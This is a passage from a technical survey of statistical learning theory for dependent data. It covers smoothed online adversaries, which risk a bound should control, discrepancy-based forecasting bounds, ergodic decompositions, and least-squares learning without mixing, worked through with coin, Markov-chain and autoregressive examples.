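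Chatterjee, Mukherjee and Sethi (2024), in *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion*, independently reached a similar result without a delay. Like Agarwal and Duchi, they assume a stable online learner and a loss that changes gradually. The stability condition is mild here because the learner exists only in the proof and exponential weights satisfies it. Their bound adds a dependence term of order $\log n$ to the divergence, while the delayed bound multiplies the divergence by $d$. They suggest that their bound is therefore better when the divergence is large. That holds for a fixed learning rate of $1/\sqrt n$. With the best learning rate, the delayed bound contains $\sqrt{d\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)}$, which never exceeds half the sum of $d$ and the divergence, so the advantage disappears if the two dependence terms are of similar size. Abélès and colleagues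 add that a delay would also remove the stability conditions from Agarwal and Duchi's theorem.

### Adversaries with limited precision

One objection to the worst-case view is that weather, text and machinery do not choose their next output to defeat a learner. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, defend the adversary as a natural abstraction for correlations between past and present. The threshold sequence is still an implausible model of real data, because by step 10,000 it requires an input specified to 10,000 binary digits. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning*, call such infinite precision an unreasonable assumption about a real-world opponent, and ask what happens if a little noise disturbs each input.

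Suppose that the adversary chooses each input as before, but uniform noise from an interval of width $\gamma$ then shifts it. For thresholds, the regret is now at most

$$2+\sqrt{2n\big(4\log n+\log(1/\gamma)\big)}.$$

The proof divides the line into bins much narrower than the noise, so two inputs are very unlikely to land in the same bin. If no two do, every threshold classifies the inputs exactly as some bin boundary would, and the infinite class behaves like a finite one. With 10,000 steps, the regret per step is at most 0.10 for noise of one millionth and at most 0.11 for noise of one trillionth. Rakhlin and colleagues say that the noise may be exponentially small in $n$. The formula supports this for $\gamma=e^{-\sqrt n}$ but not for $\gamma=e^{-n}$, where the bound exceeds $n$.

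Noise on the labels is unnecessary. The same paper shows that if the inputs are i.i.d. and an adversary picks only the labels, ordinary Rademacher complexity governs the regret, so thresholds are hard only when the adversary can also choose where to place the inputs.

Haghtalab and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Their adversary sees the whole past and chooses the distribution of the next input, whose density can be at most $1/\sigma$ times the uniform density. When $\sigma=1$ the inputs must be uniform, and as $\sigma$ approaches 0 the adversary becomes unrestricted.

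The proof places the adversary's inputs inside a larger set of independent points. At each step, we draw uniform points one after another and accept a point $x$ with probability $\sigma p(x)$, where $p$ is the density the adversary has chosen. The first accepted point has density $p$. Each draw succeeds with probability $\sigma$, so $k$ draws all fail with probability at most $e^{-\sigma k}$. For $\sigma=0.01$ and 10,000 steps, 1,382 draws per step make the chance of any failure at most 1%. If no step fails, the whole sequence lies inside a set of 13.8 million independent points, even though the adversary reacted at every step.

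A class with a small VC dimension can label even this large set in relatively few ways, and the larger size matters only through a logarithm. For a class with VC dimension $v$, the regret is of order

$$\sqrt{n\,v\log(1/\sigma)}$$

up to logarithmic factors in $n$, and an almost matching lower bound shows that the dependence on $\sigma$ is real. Under this restriction, a finite VC dimension is again enough for learning, as it is for i.i.d. data.

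*Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) defines the density limit relative to any fixed base distribution, not just the uniform one, and gives a regret bound of $\sqrt{n\,v\log(n/\sigma)}$. For thresholds with $\sigma=0.01$ and 10,000 steps, the bound is 372 errors, or 0.037 per step. Most algorithms need to know the base distribution, which is a strong requirement because i.i.d. theory allows it to be unknown. Blanchard's *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (2024) gave the first method that achieves vanishing regret per step without knowing the base distribution or assuming that some predictor in the class is correct.

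Blanchard and Kpotufe go further and allow any fixed set of permitted input distributions. For linear classifiers, they prove that learning is possible exactly when thresholds can be learned whichever single direction the inputs are projected onto. One algorithm then succeeds for every such set that allows learning, and it does not need the set as an input.

Smoothness suits inputs that contain fresh randomness at every step, such as measurements from a noisy sensor. It suits forecasting less well, because a forecaster's input usually consists of earlier observations, so given the past the next input is a single known point. This is not a problem on a finite set. For example, if the input is the present state of the two-state chain, the known state has probability 1, which is twice its probability under a fair coin toss, so $\sigma=1/2$. For real-valued observations, no positive $\sigma$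 satisfies the definition relative to a continuous base distribution, even if every new observation is noisy, so the theorems do not apply as stated.

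## Which risk should a bound control?

Block bounds control the marginal risk $R_{\text{marg}}$, while martingale and worst-case bounds control the conditional risk on seen contexts, $R_{\text{seen}}$. A forecaster usually wants to know the next-step conditional risk, $R_{\text{next}}$, instead. These risks can differ greatly however long the sequence is, so a correct and tight bound can still control the wrong risk.

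### Two coins

One coin lands heads with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. Somebody picks one of them at random and flips it forever. The predictor always outputs "heads", and we score it with the zero-one loss.

The marginal risk averages over the choice of coin, so it is $0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.8=0.5$. Given the coin, the risk is 0.2 or 0.8, and after 10,000 flips the training error is usually within 0.01 of that value. The gap $R_{\text{marg}}-\hat R$ is therefore about 0.3 half of the time and about $-0.3$ otherwise. A bound on the marginal risk that holds with 95% confidence needs a margin of about 0.3, and more flips do not reduce it.

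The process is stationary but does not mix. Two flips agree with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$ however far apart they are, compared with 0.5 for independent fair flips. A long past also reveals which coin is being flipped, so it moves the probability that most later flips are heads from 1/2 to nearly 0 or 1. The mixing coefficient $\beta(k)$ is therefore 1/2 at every gap. With two or more blocks, the penalty $2(\mu-1)\beta(a)$ in the block bound is at least 1, which exceeds any allowed failure probability.

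The martingale bound does not have this problem. $R_{\text{seen}}$ conditions only on the earlier flips, but these soon show which coin it is. The expected loss is 0.5 before the first flip, 0.32 after one head and 0.235 after two. Over 10,000 flips of the coin that favours heads, $R_{\text{seen}}$ exceeds 0.2 by only about 0.0001 on average.

In this example the marginal risk differs from all the others. On the two-state chain, which changes state with probability 0.05, it is the next-step risk that differs:

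| | "Always heads", coin that favours heads | "Always 0", chain now in state 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | about 0.2 | about 0.5 |
| Seen contexts | about 0.2 | about 0.5 |
| Next step | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Average over the rest of this sequence | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### The case for each risk

The marginal risk is the right target for a predictor that people will use on new sequences, such as a model trained on one patient's heart recordings and used on other patients. In the two-coin example, one long sequence is poor evidence about the marginal risk because it contains 10,000 flips but only one choice of coin. If we chose the coin again before each flip, the data would be i.i.d., and the training error would settle near 0.5.

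A forecaster only has to predict the future of the present sequence. Zimin and Lampert give the example of a self-driving car deciding whether there is a pedestrian in front of it. A classifier suited to the current conditions is more useful to the car than one that works well on average over all conditions. Kuznetsov and Mohri call $R_{\text{next}}$ the path-dependent error, which they describe as the "finer measure", and $R_{\text{marg}}$ the averaged error. On the two-state chain, the marginal risk gives no reason to prefer "always 0" to "always 1", even though the present state makes one of them a far better forecast.

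The choice of risk matters less if the hypothesis class contains a rule that already uses the relevant history well, because a learner then loses little by minimising the marginal risk. The no-change rule, for example, takes the present state as its input, and its risk is 0.05 under every definition. Zimin and Lampert consider the opposite case, where the learner picks a new simple predictor at every step instead of fitting one complicated function of the past.

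Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013), in *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*, object that the next-step risk keeps changing. Whether the predictor with the lowest training error does well at the next step depends on rather arbitrary details of the process. To do well at the next step in general, a learner would have to learn how the future depends on the past, which they consider very hard.

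A learner can control the conditional risk on seen contexts without any assumptions. But nobody will face those contexts again with the outcomes redrawn, and Kuznetsov and Mohri point out that this risk is not the quantity of interest in forecasting. It is still useful as an intermediate stage, because we can write

$$R_{\text{next}}(h)-\hat R(h)=\big[R_{\text{next}}(h)-R_{\text{seen}}(h)\big]+\big[R_{\text{seen}}(h)-\hat R(h)\big].$$

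The martingale bound controls the second bracket, but we need an assumption about the process to control the first. We still need one if we replace $R_{\text{next}}$ with $R_{\text{marg}}$.

### From seen contexts to the next step

The largest value of the first bracket over the class is the discrepancy, introduced in 2015 by Kuznetsov and Mohri, in *Learning Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Non-Stationary Time Series*. The journal version is *Discrepancy-Based Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Non-Stationary Time Series* (2020). They allow a different weight $q_t$ for each training step, with the weights normally adding up to 1:

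$$\mathrm{disc}(q)=\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\Big(R_{\text{next}}(h)-\sum_{t=1}^n q_t\,E\big[\ell(h,Z_t)\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_{t-1}\big]\Big).$$

For i.i.d. data it is zero. Otherwise it measures how much a predictor's loss at the next step can exceed the weighted average of its expected losses at the training steps.

The rest of the proof is the martingale argument with weights. Each step now contributes $e^{\lambda^2q_t^2/8}$ instead of $e^{\lambda^2/8}$. For $N$ predictors, losses between 0 and 1 and weights fixed in advance, we get, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

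$$R_{\text{next}}(h)\le\sum_{t=1}^n q_t\,\ell(h,Z_t)+\mathrm{disc}(q)+\|q\|_2\sqrt{\frac{\log N+\log(1/\delta)}{2}},$$

where $\|q\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_tq_t^2}$. Equal weights give $\|q\|_2=1/\sqrt n$ and the usual margin. Equal weights on only $m$ of the steps give $1/\sqrt m$. A learner can therefore reduce the discrepancy by concentrating on the most relevant steps, at the cost of a larger margin.

Suppose a learner has 10,000 steps of the two-state chain and 1,000 forecasting rules, including "always 0" and "always 1". If the last state is 0, the next-step risk of "always 1" is 0.95, while its average risk over the training steps is about 0.5, so the discrepancy with equal weights is about 0.45. Putting all the weight on the roughly 5,000 steps that also started from state 0 reduces the discrepancy to zero, because the conditional distribution at those steps is the same as at the next step.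 The margin grows only from 0.022 to 0.033.

That figure includes an extra $\log2$ under the square root. The bound requires weights fixed in advance, a limitation that Zimin and Lampert criticise, but the weights here depend on the last state. Since there are only two possible last states, it is enough to prove the bound for both, which adds the $\log2$. Kuznetsov and Mohri also have a version that holds for all weights simultaneously.

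Neither stationarity nor mixing appears in the bound. In the two-coin example, the discrepancy with equal weights is almost zero, because the early flips reveal which coin is in use and the conditional risks hardly change after that. The bound can also be good for a non-stationary process, such as a random walk that moves up or down by 1 with fixed probabilities. If each forecast is the present value plus a constant, its error depends only on the next move, so the discrepancy is zero even though the walk can move arbitrarily far from its start. Kuznetsov and Mohri use a similar walk on a circle to show that the discrepancy depends on the predictors and the loss as well as on the process. Comparing the distributions directly would give a much worse result, because the next value must be close to the present one and most past values were not.

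For infinite classes, an expected covering number replaces $N$. It counts the distinct patterns of losses that the class can produce on data from the actual process. For threshold classifiers, the number of patterns is at least $2^n$ in the worst case over all possible trees of inputs, but only 2 on a chain with states 0 and 1. A class with no useful worst-case bound can therefore have a good bound for a particular process.

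#### When data can reveal the discrepancy

The discrepancy involves the distribution of $Z_{n+1}$, which nobody has observed. Kuznetsov and Mohri therefore use the last $s$ steps as a proxy and split the discrepancy into two parts. The first part compares the last $s$ steps with the weighted training steps. A learner can estimate it by replacing each conditional expectation with the observed loss, which adds a further margin. The second part compares the next step with the last $s$ steps. A learner cannot estimate it from data and has to assume that it is small, which is reasonable if the process drifts slowly.

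Suppose no predictor's conditional risk changes by more than $\gamma$ from one step to the next. If we train on the last $s$ steps with equal weights, the discrepancy is at most $\gamma(s+1)/2$. For 1,000 predictors and $\gamma=0.0001$, the best choice of $s$ is about 790. The discrepancy is then at most 0.040 and the margin is 0.079, so the next-step risk is at most 0.12 above the training error. Adding older data would not improve this bound. The sum of the discrepancy and the margin is proportional to $\gamma^{1/3}$. Kuznetsov and Mohri cite a lower bound with the same exponent, which Barve and Long proved in 1996 for classification with independent but drifting data, so some such limit on drift is unavoidable.

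On the two-state chain, the slow-drift assumption fails whenever the state changes. A window of 20 steps, the average length of a run, often includes steps from both states, and its margin for 1,000 predictors is 0.50. The weights that removed the discrepancy came from knowing that the process is a Markov chain with fixed transition probabilities. One can therefore estimate from data only the part of the discrepancy that does not involve the future.

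#### Learning from similar histories

Zimin and Lampert choose the weights from the data, using a rule with a proof of convergence. To estimate the risk at the next step, they compare the last $d$ observations with every earlier stretch of $d$ observations, and weight the loss that followed each stretch by how similar that stretch is to the last $d$ observations. On a chain with two states, this means using the steps that started from the current state.

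If observations are real numbers, no history repeats exactly, so the method needs further assumptions. Zimin and Lampert assume that the process is stationary and β-mixing, that every region of possible histories has probability roughly proportional to its size, and that similar histories lead to similar risks. The weighted estimate then converges to the conditional risk given the last $d$ observations, for all predictors at once. This risk equals $R_{\text{next}}$ only if older observations add no information. Long histories also make close matches rare, so the amount of data needed grows quickly with $d$.

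The experiments used 100 randomly generated hidden Markov processes, in which an unseen state determined the correct rule for classifying points in a square. Linear classifiers were trained on 5,000 observations, and their error was measured on 5,000 fresh draws of the next observation. Across a wide range of settings, the method consistently beat ordinary training, which weights all examples equally. It also beat training on just the most recent observations. Matching only the previous observation was often enough for a noticeable gain.

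Since the best predictor changes from step to step, a learner cannot converge to one predictor. *Learning Theory for Conditional Risk Minimization* (2017) instead requires that, as data accumulate, the difference between the next-step risk of the learner's chosen predictor and the lowest next-step risk in the class tend to zero in probability. The paper's criteria for when this is possible use discrepancies between pairs of time steps.

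*MACRO* turns this idea into a more practical algorithm. The algorithm requires a computable upper limit on the discrepancy between any two steps. For a Markov chain with finitely many states, the limit can be 0 if the two steps start from the same state and 1 otherwise. The algorithm runs a separate learner for each group of similar conditions and updates it only with observations made under those conditions. On the two-state chain, it runs two learners, each with about 5,000 observations. The guarantee holds only if every learner in use receives enough updates, and *MACRO* includes the caveat that it may be impossible to verify a useful limit on the discrepancy for real data.

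### From the next step to the long run

Shalizi and Kontorovich propose a different target, the average loss over the whole future of the sequence that supplied the training data. Their argument relies on a classical theorem that every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones. A stationary process is ergodic if its long-run averages are the same on almost every sequence it can produce. The two-state chain is ergodic, but the two-coin process is not, because its long-run share of heads can be 0.8 or 0.2. We can think of a stationary process as first picking an ergodic component at random, such as one of the coins, and then generating the entire sequence from it.

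A learner with one sequence is "stuck" in one component and will never meet the others. Shalizi and Kontorovich therefore define the risk given the component,

$$R_{\text{comp}}(h)=E\big[\ell(h,Z)\mid\text{component}\big],$$

which is 0.2 or 0.8 for "always heads". In their definition of predictive PAC learning, there must be a sample size beyond which, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the training error of every predictor in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of this risk.

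Their main theorem is that a sample size sufficient for every component is also sufficient for the mixture. This follows because the mixture's failure probability is a weighted average of the components' failure probabilities, each of which is at most $\delta$. The theorem holds even when mixing fails as badly as possible. With $q$ equally likely coins, $\beta(k)$ is $1-1/q$ at every gap, and if the bias is drawn from a continuous range, it is 1, but in both cases the bound for i.i.d. flips applies unchanged.

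The smaller sample size comes from the choice of which risk to bound. An earlier result by Pestov on such mixtures of i.i.d. sequences bounded the next-step risk, and required the sample size that i.i.d. data would need for accuracy $\varepsilon/2$ and failure probability $\delta\varepsilon$. For a single predictor with $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 5,350 examples for this requirement, compared with about 740 for accuracy $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$.

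The risk given the component is also the long-run average of future conditional risks:

$$R_{\text{comp}}(h)=\lim_{m\to\infty}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^mE\big[\ell(h,Z_{n+i})\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n\big].$$

If the two-state chain is now in state 0, the expected error of "always 0" is 0.05 at the next step, 0.21 averaged over the next 10 steps, and 0.455 averaged over the next 100. The risk that a bound should control therefore depends on how long the predictor will be used.

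Training error approximates this long-run risk only if the sequence has visited its contexts in typical proportions. Suppose the chain spends a fraction $0.5+x$ of the training steps in state 1. The training error of "always 0" is then $0.5+x$, its risk on seen contexts is about $0.5+0.9x$, and its long-run risk is 0.5. The martingale bound covers only the difference between the first two, which is about $0.1x$ of the total difference of $x$. To cover the rest, we need a limit on how far $x$ can be from zero, and mixing provides one. Ergodicity guarantees that $x$ tends to zero, but not at any particular rate, so Shalizi and Kontorovich also require a common limit on the β coefficients of the components.

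Mixing can also link the long-run risk to a forecast for a particular time, if that time is far enough ahead. Kuznetsov and Mohri (2016), in *Generalization bounds for non-stationary mixing processes*, show that for losses between 0 and 1, the conditional risk $s$ steps ahead differs from the marginal risk at that time by at most $\varphi(s)$. On the two-state chain, $\varphi(1)=0.45$, which equals the difference between 0.5 and 0.05. At 50 steps the limit is 0.0026, so the present state has almost no effect. Zimin and Lampert observe that Kuznetsov and Mohri's bound on the path-dependent error is useful only if the forecast horizon grows with the amount of data. At such long horizons, the path-dependent error is close to the averaged one.

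Zimin and Lampert also found this issue in the stability bounds of Mohri and Rostamizadeh, whose published theorem fails for the next-step risk. They report that a 2013 manuscript adds the assumption that dropping recent observations from the past does not change the expected loss at the next step. For a mixing process, this assumption makes the next-step risk nearly equal to the marginal risk, so the corrected theorem does not help a forecaster whose next observation depends on the last one.

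### From one sequence to another

If a stationary process is ergodic, it has only one component, and $R_{\text{comp}}$ equals the marginal risk. A guarantee on the long-run risk for one sequence then also applies to new sequences. Without ergodicity, it may not limit the risk on new sequences at all.

Kuznetsov and Mohri prove this with a process like the two coins. There are two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with a fixed label, and a single coin toss decides which one appears at every step. A learner that sees only $x_1$ gets no information about the label of $x_2$, so for any algorithm we can choose that label to be the opposite of what the algorithm tends to predict. At arbitrarily large sample sizes, the algorithm's marginal risk is then at least 1/2 above the best in the class with probability at least 1/8. A learner that has fitted the label of $x_1$ still has a next-step risk of zero,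 because $x_2$ will never appear.

They conclude that mixing is necessary for learning with the averaged error, but the theorem shows only that some assumption is necessary. The number-halving process described earlier never mixes, yet the delayed online-to-PAC bound covers its marginal risk for suitable losses.

For a non-stationary process, the marginal risk also changes with time, and mixing does not prevent this. Independent draws from a normal distribution whose mean rises by 1 at every step mix perfectly, but old draws say little about new ones. The bound on the averaged error therefore includes twice the average of

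$$\bar d(t)=\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\big|E[\ell(h,Z_t)]-E[\ell(h,Z_{n+1})]\big|.$$

This term is zero for stationary processes. If the two-state chain always starts in state 0 and the losses depend on the current state, the term is only about 0.001 for 10,000 steps, because the starting state soon has little effect on the chain's distribution.

McDonald and Shalizi (2017), in *Rademacher Complexity of Stationary Sequences*, argue that with a single sequence from a stationary source, one loses nothing by assuming that the source is ergodic. This is correct for long-run averages, but the marginal risk can still be hard to estimate. Suppose the two-state chain changes state with probability one in a million at each step. It is ergodic, yet 99% of sequences of 10,000 steps contain no change. Those sequences look the same as sequences from a process that picks a state once and keeps it.

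This chain is also a counterexample to the paper's main theorem. The theorem bounds the expected largest gap between marginal risk and training error by the ordinary Rademacher complexity, without assuming mixing. For the two predictors "always 0" and "always 1", the expected largest gap over 10,000 steps is about 0.5, while the complexity is about 0.008. The proof treats redrawn observations as independent of the training sequence, although their distributions depend on that sequence's past. In effect, it replaces the marginal risk with the risk on seen contexts.

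Collecting several independent sequences does help. The average loss on each sequence then counts as one i.i.d. example, however dependent its steps are. With 100 sequences and 1,000 predictors, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.22 for performance on a new sequence, however long the sequences are.

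## Does dependence reduce the effective number of examples?

On 10,000 steps of the two-state chain, the spectral bound gives the accuracy of 526 independent examples, and the martingale bound gives the accuracy of 10,000. The two bounds control different risks, so comparing them does not show whether dependence reduces the effective number of examples. To find out, we use the marginal risk with squared-error loss from here on and change only what the learner has to predict. We measure success by the excess risk, which is the trained predictor's risk minus the lowest risk in the hypothesis class.

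### One process, two tasks

Let $x_t=0.9\,x_{t-1}+\eta_t$, where the $\eta_t$ are independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and the process starts in its stationary distribution. Each $x_t$ then has variance $v=1/(1-0.9^2)\approx5.26$, and values $k$ steps apart have correlation $0.9^k$.

In the first task, the learner predicts every value with the same constant. The best constant is the mean $\mu$ of the process (zero here, but the learner doesn't know that), and the excess risk of a constant $c$ is $(c-\mu)^2$. Least squares returns the sample average, so the expected excess risk is the variance of that average:

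$$\frac vn\big(1+2(0.9+0.9^2+\dots)\big)=\frac{19v}n=\frac{100}n.$$

The average of $n/19$ independent draws would estimate the mean equally well. A cleverer method does not help, even if the learner knows the coefficient 0.9. A process with mean $\mu$ satisfies $x_t-0.9x_{t-1}=0.1\mu+\eta_t$, so each difference is an independent observation of $0.1\mu$ with variance 1. Averaging the differences estimates $0.1\mu$ with variance $1/n$, and so $\mu$ with variance $100/n$.

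In the second task, the learner predicts $x_t$ by $b\,x_{t-1}$ and chooses $b$ by least squares. The error of the estimate is

$$\hat b-0.9=\frac{\sum_t x_{t-1}\eta_t}{\sum_t x_{t-1}^2}.$$

Each product in the numerator has mean zero given the past, so the products are uncorrelated and the numerator has variance $nv$. The denominator is close to $nv$, so the variance of $\hat b$ is about $1/(nv)$. The excess risk of a coefficient $b$ is $(b-0.9)^2v$, so the expected excess risk of $\hat b$ is about $1/n$. This doesn't depend on $v$, so it is the same for every true coefficient between $-1$ and $1$, including $0$, where the data are independent.

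With 10,000 steps, the expected excess risk is 0.01 in the first task and 0.0001 in the second, although both classes have one parameter. In the first task, independent draws from the same distribution would give 0.0005.

The difference comes from the residuals, which are the target minus the best prediction in the class. In the first task, the residual $x_t-\mu$ has conditional expectation $0.9(x_{t-1}-\mu)$, so residuals keep the same sign for many steps and add up. In the second, the residual is $\eta_t$, a martingale difference. The second task is realisable because the linear class contains the true conditional mean $0.9x_{t-1}$, whereas the class of constants used in the first task does not. Similarly, in the two-state chain, dependence reduces the effective number of examples by a factor of 19 for estimating the share of time in state 1, but does not reduce it for estimating the probability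 of a change, because the changes are independent.

Dependence still affects the second task through the denominator. Squares $x_t^2$ that are $k$ steps apart have correlation $0.81^k$, so their average over 10,000 steps is as accurate as the average of about 1,050 independent values. The denominator therefore has a typical error of 4%, which changes the excess risk by a few per cent instead of by a factor of 19.

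If the definition of effective sample size depends only on the process, the effective sample size is the same for all such tasks. Halgryn and colleagues, for example, define it using τ-mixing coefficients. For 10,000 steps of the two-state chain, their formula for exponential mixing guarantees an effective sample size of about 76, regardless of what is being estimated.

### Linear systems that mix slowly or not at all

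The least-squares calculation extends to systems with many variables. *Learning Without Mixing* (Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues, 2018) studies the system $X_{t+1}=AX_t+\eta_t$, where $X_t$ is a vector and the learner estimates the matrix $A$ from one sequence. Control engineers face this problem when they fit a model to a machine using data recorded while it runs.

For a single variable with coefficient $a$, their error in estimating $a$ is of order $\sqrt{(1-|a|)/n}$ when $|a|$ is clearly below 1 and of order $1/n$ when $|a|$ is very close to 1. Above 1, it shrinks exponentially, like $|a|^{-n}$. Systems nearer to instability are easier to estimate because past noise persists and makes the states larger, which strengthens the signal relative to the new noise. With 10,000 steps, the standard error is 0.0044 for $a=0.9$ and 0.0014 for $a=0.99$. Mixing bounds predict the opposite trend. For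 estimating the mean, the same 10,000 steps are equivalent to 526 independent points at $a=0.9$ but only 50 at $a=0.99$. The guarantee still holds at $a=1$, where the process is a random walk and never mixes.

The main difficulty in the proof is the denominator. Showing that the sum of squares is close to its expectation would require mixing, but a small estimation error only requires that the sum not be too *small*. Simchowitz and colleagues ensure this with a block martingale small-ball condition. A process $Z$ satisfies it with block length $k$, size $\nu$ and probability $p$ if, after every possible past,

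$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^kP\big(|Z_{j+i}|\ge\nu\;\big|\;\text{past up to }j\big)\ge p.$$

In words, the process cannot get stuck near zero. Whatever has happened so far, each block has a fair chance of containing large values. Multiplying these chances over successive blocks gives

$$P\Big(\sum_{t=1}^nZ_t^2\le\frac{\nu^2p^2}8\,k\lfloor n/k\rfloor\Big)\le e^{-\lfloor n/k\rfloor p^2/8}.$$

For a vector process, the condition must hold for its component in every direction.

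Our process with coefficient 0.9 satisfies the condition with $k=20$. Ten steps after any starting point, the noise added since then has variance 4.6. A Gaussian variable is at least one standard deviation from zero with probability 0.3 or more, whatever its mean. For at least half of the 20 steps, the accumulated noise has at least this variance, so $p=0.15$ and $\nu^2=4.6$. For 100,000 steps, the inequality guarantees that the average of $x_t^2$ exceeds 0.013, except with probability below one in a million. The true average is 5.26. The method therefore gives the right dependence on $n$, but its constant is too small by a factor of about 400.

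Longer blocks allow a larger $\nu$ but leave fewer blocks, so the sequence must be longer before the bound applies. Block length has no other effect in the theorem. Simchowitz and colleagues also keep mixing out of the final error by bounding the ratio of $\sum x_{t-1}\eta_t$ to $\sqrt{\sum x_{t-1}^2}$ as a whole, since unusually large states inflate both. Separate bounds on the two would get worse as the system mixes more slowly. For systems whose matrix is a rotation times a number clearly below 1, a lower bound matches their result up to logarithmic factors.

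### Classes that contain the conditional mean

Linearity is not essential. In *Learning with little mixing*, Ziemann and Tu (2022) consider targets of the form $Y_t=f_\star(X_t)+W_t$, where the function class contains $f_\star$ and the noise $W_t$ is a martingale difference. The inputs may depend on each other and on earlier noise. Taking $Y_t=X_{t+1}$ gives the problem of learning how a system evolves.

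Let $g=\hat f-f_\star$ be the error of the least-squares predictor. Since $\hat f$ fits the training data at least as well as $f_\star$ does, $\sum(W_t-g(X_t))^2\le\sum W_t^2$, which simplifies to $\sum g(X_t)^2\le2\sum W_tg(X_t)$. Doubling this inequality and subtracting $\sum g(X_t)^2$ from both sides gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^ng(X_t)^2\;\le\;M_n:=\sup_f\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\big(4W_tf(X_t)-f(X_t)^2\big),$$

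where $f$ ranges over all differences between members of the class and $f_\star$. The noise enters only through a martingale, so the bounds on $M_n$ are the same as for independent inputs. The subtracted square stops predictors far from $f_\star$ from dominating the supremum. For the class of linear predictors $b\,x_{t-1}$ in the earlier example, $M_n$ is about $4/n$.

This controls the error at the inputs in the training sequence. To control it on new inputs, Ziemann and Tu need an error that is large on average to show up in the training sequence too. Only one direction matters, as in the small-ball argument. They assume trajectory hypercontractivity, which limits the fourth moment of every difference $f$ by its second:

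$$E\Big[\frac1n\sum_tf(X_t)^4\Big]\le C\Big(E\Big[\frac1n\sum_tf(X_t)^2\Big]\Big)^\alpha,\qquad1\le\alpha\le2.$$

Every bounded class satisfies this condition with $\alpha=1$. Requiring $\alpha=2$ excludes errors concentrated on very rare inputs, which a sequence could easily miss. On a chain with finitely many states, the condition always holds with $\alpha=2$ and $C$ equal to one over the probability of the rarest state.

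Their main theorem, for differences no larger than $B$, bounds the expected excess risk by

$$8\,E[M_n]+r^2+B^2N_r\exp\Big(-\frac{n\,r^{4-2\alpha}}{8C\,\Gamma^2}\Big).$$

Here $r$ is an accuracy we choose, $N_r$ is the number of functions needed to approximate all differences of size $r$, and dependence among the inputs is measured by $\Gamma$, which equals 1 for independent inputs. If $\alpha=2$, the exponent no longer contains $r$, so we can make $r^2$ negligible and the last term vanishes exponentially fast. After an initial period called the burn-in, only $8E[M_n]$ remains, and it has the i.i.d. rate.

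If $\alpha=1$, the exponent is proportional to $nr^2/\Gamma^2$. The last term is then small only if $r^2$ is at least of order $\Gamma^2/n$, and dependence is again a factor in the leading term.

The waiting period can be long. For the two-state chain, where $\Gamma^2\approx380$ and $C=2$, the last term falls below $1/n$ only after about 113,000 steps if $B=1$ and $N_r=1{,}000$. But $\Gamma^2$ may grow with $n$, so the theorem also covers inputs whose dependence fades more slowly than exponentially. For classes with finitely many parameters and $\alpha=2$, it is enough that $\Gamma^2$ grows more slowly than $n^b$ for some $b<1$.

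### When the class lacks the conditional mean

Realisability is a strong assumption, because few models of weather or markets contain the true conditional mean. Without it, the residuals are no longer martingale differences, and the natural tool is the block method. On the two-state chain, much of that method's loss came from using Hoeffding's inequality instead of Bernstein's. In *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024) show when Bernstein's inequality can remove the loss for a whole class.

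Let $V_1,\dots,V_n$ be mean-zero quantities between $-b$ and $b$. Group them into blocks of length $k$ and suppose that the blocks are independent of one another, with any dependence inside them. The sum $\bar V$ over one block lies between $-bk$ and $bk$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the average of the $V_t$ by

$$b\sqrt{\frac{2k\log(1/\delta)}n}.$$

This is the i.i.d. bound with $n/k$ in place of $n$, and the loss occurs even if all the $V_t$ are in fact independent. Bernstein's inequality, applied to the same blocks, gives

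$$2\sqrt{\frac{E[\bar V^2]}k\cdot\frac{\log(1/\delta)}n}+\frac{4bk\log(1/\delta)}{3n}.$$

The first term contains the variance of the block sum. If the $V_t$ are uncorrelated, then $E[\bar V^2]/k$ is the variance of a single $V_t$, and the block length drops out. If the $V_t$ are constant within each block, it is $k$ times that variance, so the factor of $k$ remains. The block length always multiplies the second term, but this term shrinks like $1/n$ and matters only when $n$ is small.

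On the two-state chain with blocks of 100 steps, $E[\bar V^2]/k$ is about 17 times the variance of $V_t$ if $V_t$ is the state minus its mean. If $V_t$ instead records whether the chain changed, minus 0.05, the ratio is exactly 1, so dependence does not reduce the effective number of examples in the long run. Hoeffding's inequality gives a factor of 100 in both cases. If we treat the blocks as exactly independent and take $\delta=0.05$, the first Bernstein term exceeds the second after about 800 steps for the state, but only after about 250,000 for the changes.

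#### From one average to a whole class

A learning bound needs this inequality to hold for many predictors at once, which brings back the factor unless the class has further structure. Here $V_t=W_tg(X_t)$, where $W_t$ is the residual of the best predictor $f_\star$ in the class and $g$ is the difference between another predictor and $f_\star$. If the class has a fixed number of parameters, the differences that matter have a root-mean-square size $r$ of about $1/\sqrt n$. If the $V_t$ are also uncorrelated, the first Bernstein term is of order $r/\sqrt n=1/n$. If we know only that $g$ is bounded by a constant, the second term is of order $k/n$, which is $k$ times the first however large $n$ is.

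Ziemann and colleagues therefore require that a difference which is small on average also has small extremes. They call a class weakly sub-Gaussian if, for some $L$ and some $\eta$ between 0 (exclusive) and 1,

$$\|g\|_{\Psi_p}\le L\,\|g\|_{L^2}^\eta,\qquad\|g\|_{\Psi_p}=\sup_{m\ge1}m^{-1/p}\big(E|g(X)|^m\big)^{1/m}.$$

Here $\|g\|_{L^2}$ is the root-mean-square size of $g$, and $p$ is at least 2. For $p=\infty$, the left side is the largest absolute value of $g$. The second Bernstein term is now of order $k\,r^\eta/n$, which drops below the first once $n$ is well above $k^{2/\eta}$.

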